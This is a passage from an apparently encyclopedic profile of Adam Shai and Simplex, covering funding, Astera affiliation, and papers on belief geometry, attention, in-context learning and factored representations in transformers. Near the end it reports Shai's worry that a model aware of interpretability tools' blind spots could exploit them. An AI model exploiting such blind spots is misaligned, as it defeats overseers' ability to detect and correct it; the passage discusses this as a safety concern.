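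The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives the final figure, a recommendation of $74,000 for Simplex, and lists $45,000 in speculation grants beside it. Under a rule the fund had explained the year before, speculation grants count towards the total, so the decision added $29,000 in new money. Only $5,000 of the recommendation came from the main panel. The other $69,000 came from a simulated recommender that averaged the judgements of everyone in the round. Timaeus, another research group with a mathematical approach to neural networks, got $343,000. Simplex's $74,000 could not have paid four researchers for a year, so the hiring plan needed other funders, and the Astera Institute became one of them.

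### The case for safety

In the interview with Filan, Shai's most concrete argument for the safety value of the work concerned sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activations into simpler parts called features, each standing for one recognisable thing. Researchers have no good way to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody knows what the right ones are. With a process like Mess3, the correct beliefs are known exactly, so researchers can compare a tool's output with them.

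Belief states and features are probably different things, as the founders say. Riechers offered the working hypothesis that features are short descriptions that help to pick out a belief state. Until someone establishes how the two are related, a sparse autoencoder's poor score would be hard to interpret, because the autoencoder could miss the belief pattern and still find real features.

Shai made a similar argument about evaluations, the tests that developers use to measure what a model can do. He thinks better evaluations will require a clearer idea of what a capability is. His example was abstraction, which he reduced to a minimal task, as he had done for his rats. Suppose one process prints A, then B, then either letter at random, and repeats, while another does the same with X and Y. A transformer could learn both without representing the structure they share. To find out, researchers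 could give it sequences that mix the two alphabets and weren't in its training data, then check whether it still predicts as well as possible.

The theory also predicts that if the transformer has learned the shared structure, the belief patterns for the two processes should line up in the residual stream. Otherwise, they may lie in separate directions. Shai suspected that limited space could push networks towards abstraction, because a model that can't store every pattern separately has to overlap them.

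He hoped to extend this to behaviour outside the training data in general, where safety failures are hard to foresee. If researchers could connect a model's internal structure to everything it might output, they would know the range of its possible behaviour before seeing it. Shai called this "an enormous amount of work" and did not claim the theory was ready for the largest models. In 2024 the abstraction test was still a proposal, and predicting unfamiliar behaviour was a more distant hope.

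Riechers put more weight on decisions. He said people argue about the probability of disaster from AI without understanding the mechanisms well enough to know what outcomes they are assigning probabilities to. Better understanding might suggest new ways to intervene, or it might show that things will go badly whatever developers do, which would also be worth knowing.

Filan objected that the theory is mostly about an observer making inferences about a process that someone else generates, whereas much of the concern about AI is about systems that act and change the world. Riechers answered that computational mechanics has a counterpart to the epsilon-machine for this case, the epsilon-transducer, which describes the smallest memory needed by a device with both inputs and outputs. He called the existing work preliminary and said that Simplex didn't have the capacity to pursue it. Shai added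 that transducers might eventually help define what it means for an agent to understand part of the world or contain a model of itself, but that nobody had done this work yet. Their answers largely concede the objection. In both of the 2024 experiments, the network's predictions could not affect what came next.

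## Research leadership, mentoring and present position

In mid-2024 Simplex was two founders trying to raise the money to hire four people. At the end of that year, Shai wrote in a New Year post on LessWrong that he had underestimated how hard and time-consuming fundraising would be. He compared starting Simplex to starting an academic laboratory, "except not in academia, and with someone else". Over the next year or so, Simplex gained a wealthy backer and then became part of it.

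### Simplex inside the Astera Institute

The Astera Institute, a private research organisation in Emeryville, California, with an endowment of more than $3 billion, backed Simplex. By February 2025 Shai and Riechers were giving their address on papers as "Simplex, Astera Institute". In August 2025, however, Mahalingam's interview for Astera still described Simplex as a research organisation and "Astera grantee", which suggests an outside group funded by a grant. Astera's job notice *Research Scientist*, from about February 2026, offers a post at Simplex as employment with Astera. Simplex therefore probably became part of Astera between August 2025 and February 2026, although the shared address shows that the two had close ties well before that.

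According to the February notice, Simplex leads the safety part of an Astera programme then called Obelisk. Astera had renamed the programme Neuro-AI by 25 March, the date of Simplex's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026). The other two parts are about how neural activity becomes conscious experience and how to engineer intelligence with ideas from neuroscience. On its safety page, Astera calls Simplex its largest effort in that area.

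Simplex has not published a headcount. Its February 2026 paper has nine authors, seven of whom gave Simplex as their address, so the group had at least seven members by then. Simplex calls itself "a small team" in *Research Scientist*, a job notice with a salary range of $140,000 to $200,000 that was still circulating in June 2026. Both job notices also mention a team in London but don't name its members.

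Sources give Shai different titles. Astera's staff page lists him as "Simplex Co-Lead – Obelisk", and in April 2026 Astera's *Team* page gave Riechers the same title. "Obelisk" is the programme's old name. MATS calls Shai a research lead who co-founded Simplex and now leads its research. These titles are compatible, since MATS also calls Riechers a research lead and says he co-leads the team.

By September 2026 Astera had replaced the team page with a shorter one, *Leadership*, which lists neither founder. The new page also omits Astera's research fellows, so Astera probably cut the list down to senior managers. It includes a chief scientist for neuroscience and a head of AI research but nobody for safety. In late November MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* page still listed both men as research leads at Simplex. Such biographies can go out of date, but there is no sign that Shai had left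 by December 2026.

### How attention updates beliefs

The 2024 experiment with Mess3 did not show how a transformer gets from one belief to the next. Bayes' rule computes each new belief from the one before it, whereas an attention head processes all the earlier letters at once. To find out how a transformer updates its beliefs despite this difference, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on many versions of Mess3 and analyzed the attention step in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*.

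They found that each letter adds an arrow to the network's running estimate. The arrow points towards one corner of the belief triangle, and it shrinks by a constant factor for every step back in the text. The factor is 1 − 3*x*, where *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, because the process itself forgets its past at that rate. With *x* = 0.15, a letter one step back counts for 0.55 as much as the current one, a letter two steps back for 0.30 and a letter three steps back for 0.17. The sum comes out as

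*estimate* = *starting belief* + the sum, over all letters seen, of (*belief given that letter alone* − *starting belief*).

This does not fully implement Bayes' rule, which accounts for letters in combination. The network's next stage, which works on each position separately, transforms the result into the correct pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully explain that step.

Their theory also made the riskier prediction that a single attention head should fail when *x* is above one third. The process then tends to leave its current state, so an A is evidence for state 1 now, against it one step later and for it again the step after that. This corresponds to a negative factor, 1 − 3*x*, but attention weights can't be negative. Single-head networks did predict worse, and networks with two heads recovered the full pattern by using them to push in opposite directions. The theory matched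 the networks best when *α*, the probability that a state emits its own letter, was between 0.2 and 0.6. The match was looser outside that range, and the original experiment used 0.85.

ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025. Mateusz Piotrowski, then at MATS, discovered the mechanism and ran most of the experiments. Shai, the last author, supervised the project, and Filan managed it.

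### In-context learning

Language models can get better at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) attributes this to training data that mixes many sources. Suppose each training text is a run of flips from one of two coins, which land heads 80 and 20 per cent of the time respectively. An ideal predictor initially gives heads a 50 per cent probability. It raises this to 68 per cent after one head and 76 per cent after two, because each head makes it more likely that the text came from the coin that favours heads. A network must learn to make similar adjustments within each text to predict such data well.

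The experiment used transformers trained on flips from varying numbers of biased coins. When there were many coins, the prediction loss fell as a power of the number of flips seen. Simplex also credits the theory with explaining induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The coin experiment can't test that explanation, because the order of past flips carries no information. The theory describes how a model works out which familiar source is active, so a prompt that teaches a model something absent from its training would need a further explanation. *Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) presented this line of work on the AI Alignment Forum in July.

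### Quantum and more general representations

In the early theory, a network's beliefs were assumed to be probabilities over hidden states, and so to lie in a simplex. But for some sequences, an ordinary hidden Markov model may need far more states than a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics. In the quantum model, the observer's state is a short list of numbers that need not be probabilities, as long as the predictions for visible symbols are valid probabilities. "Post-quantum" models relax the rules further.

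Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, asked which kind of description networks use for sequences whose compact description isn't classical. They trained transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on such sequences and found the compact patterns in all of them. "Nominally" means that only the geometry is quantum, since these are ordinary networks on ordinary computers. Simplex later reused one process of this general type, the Bloch Walk, which emits four symbols and has a state of three numbers that vary in only two dimensions. The result changes what interpretability researchers should look for, because a pattern that doesn't fit inside a simplex may still be a belief geometry.

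### Splitting a world model into factors

A bigger obstacle to applying the theory to language models is that natural text has an enormous number of possible hidden states. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested one way around it. If five machines run side by side, each with a three-dimensional state, a network that tracks every combination needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracks each machine separately needs only 5 × 2 = 10. Tracking them separately loses nothing as long as the machines are conditionally independent, meaning that each new token updates the belief about each machine without linking it to the others.

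The group combined three Mess3 processes with two Bloch Walks and gave each of the 432 possible combinations of outputs its own token, so the tokens did not reveal that there were five processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the residual stream. The theory predicted 10 if the network tracked the processes separately and 135 if it tracked them jointly. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint pattern. Runs with 480 dimensions, which had enough room for it, gave similar results and are stronger evidence. Regression also recovered all five belief patterns from the residual stream, where they occupied subspaces nearly at right angles to one another.

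The group then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so its beliefs about the five machines become correlated, and tracking each machine separately becomes inaccurate. At every noise level, the networks first compressed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With heavy noise, they later spread into more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. It may also reflect a more ordinary tendency of networks to make the largest and easiest gains first in training.

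The experiment has the same weakness as the original Mess3 test because, as the group acknowledges, the belief and the prediction for the next output determine each other in all five machines. RRXOR is therefore still the better evidence that networks keep more information than they need to predict the next token. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2026, with Shai as first author and Shai and Riechers as its two contacts.

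### Real language models and outside tests

All four papers test their theories on synthetic data. The exception among the group's publications is *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, a workshop paper by Jake Ward, Riechers and Shai that studies real models but doesn't test for belief geometry. Shallow Review lists it in *Representation structure and geometry*. A LoRA is a small trainable addition to a model's frozen weights, and rank 1 is the smallest kind. On its home page, Simplex summarises the finding as reasoning performance arising from "minimal, interpretable changes" to a base model.

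In 2026, Simplex was trying to find belief geometry in real language models without being told where to look. Researchers elsewhere have also tried. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains why success is hard to confirm. Natural text has no labels for its hidden states, so a triangle in a model's activations might represent the model's uncertainty among three possibilities, or might only appear to. The paper concludes that the tools for settling such questions don't yet exist.

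The closest thing to an outside replication of the factoring result came in November 2026. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that react to each other. A linear formula recovered the beliefs about both agents, accounting for at least 99.2 per cent of the variation. The group then replaced the network's belief about one agent with one from a different sequence, which moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to what they should be under the new belief. Such interventions are stronger evidence than regression alone because they show that the network uses the pattern.

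Ehrlich and colleagues also found that some processes did not respond well to this kind of editing, and that merging symbols so that the data recorded less detail could break the factoring and force the network to use more dimensions. This matters for language because a text records only part of what its writer and the world were doing. The replication is only partly independent, because two of its four authors, Fernando Rosas and Alexander Boyd, also worked on the factoring paper. It partly answers Filan's objection about systems that act, since it models the agents as transducers, but the transformer itself still takes no actions.

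In its March 2026 notice, Simplex describes "an entire team" for stress-testing its framework and finding where the theory breaks down. An internal team has a conflict of interest, but it also knows the theory well enough to find the weak points. The team's value will depend on whether Simplex publishes the failures it finds. In February 2026, the list of work on the group's site included no paper devoted to such failures.

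### Mentoring and community work

Shai and Riechers jointly run a stream at MATS. According to MATS, they meet scholars in person early on to teach them the theory, then hold weekly meetings to answer questions and unblock research. They look for people who can work fairly independently and lead a project. Suggested topics include in-context learning, behaviour on unfamiliar data, and ways to benchmark sparse autoencoders. Piotrowski's paper is the clearest product of Shai's mentoring at MATS, since the student made the central discovery and the supervisors helped turn it into a theory.

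Piotrowski and colleagues cite K. Pepper's June 2024 hackathon entry on recurrent networks as evidence that belief patterns aren't unique to transformers. Simplex has since put a demonstration on its home page in which a recurrent network with only 42 parameters learns a fractal in the visitor's browser. Readers who want the theory first can start with the introductory forum series on computational mechanics. Shai and Riechers also presented their programme in June 2024 at the FAR Seminar, a series of talks on AI safety, and an early version of Simplex's website featured the recording.

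Shai's link to the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, is less clear. The institute's page on him repeats his standard biography and lists no post, fellowship or event, so it is not evidence that he works there.

### Recent views

In the 2025 interview with Mahalingam, Shai said that most people wrongly think of AI systems as engineered programs. Developers set up the conditions for training and then "press play", but they don't design the system that results. In a forum comment he divided the process into levels. The training set-up produces weights, the weights turn inputs into activations, and the activations produce behaviour. Someone who understands one level completely may still need a lot of work to understand the next, just as a one-line equation of motion can take a long calculation to solve. Shai argues that AI safety researchers should try to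 understand the last level, behaviour.

He also thinks that interpretability researchers lack a theory of what they are looking for. He told Mahalingam that the field had made enormous progress and in many ways overtaken neuroscience, but that researchers often can't tell whether a finding will hold in situations they haven't tested. "What's the type signature of that understanding?" he asked, using a programming term for the types of input a function takes and output it returns. So far Simplex has an answer only for synthetic data.

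Shai's laboratory experience makes him doubt that better access will be enough. In another comment he wrote that many interpretability researchers seem to believe neuroscience would be solved if scientists could record every neuron and run any experiment they liked. He disagrees, and thinks interpretability has more to learn from neuroscience's failures than from its successes. He sounds more enthusiastic in interviews about networks in which researchers can "look at everything". He worries most about overconfidence. If developers believe their tools catch everything, they may release a dangerous system, and a model with information about the tools' blind spots could exploit them.

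New AI capabilities still surprise Shai. After building a collection of notes that let coding models find their own context, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable, might already be possible without further training. He later softened this to "at least plausible" and said his main point was that people underestimate what existing models can do.

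Shai hopes that the theory will also apply to brains, and Simplex's 2026 notices include a plan to test it on real brain data. His view of what matters in a brain has changed since his thesis on the electrical behaviour of single cells. In a comment on whether large-scale patch clamping of neurons could make it possible to emulate a whole brain, he listed practical problems, including how much the results depend on the angle of the slice and the recipe for the fluid around it. He thought voltage imaging was more likely to work. He also didn't accept the premise that an emulation needs to capture the electrical properties of single neurons.
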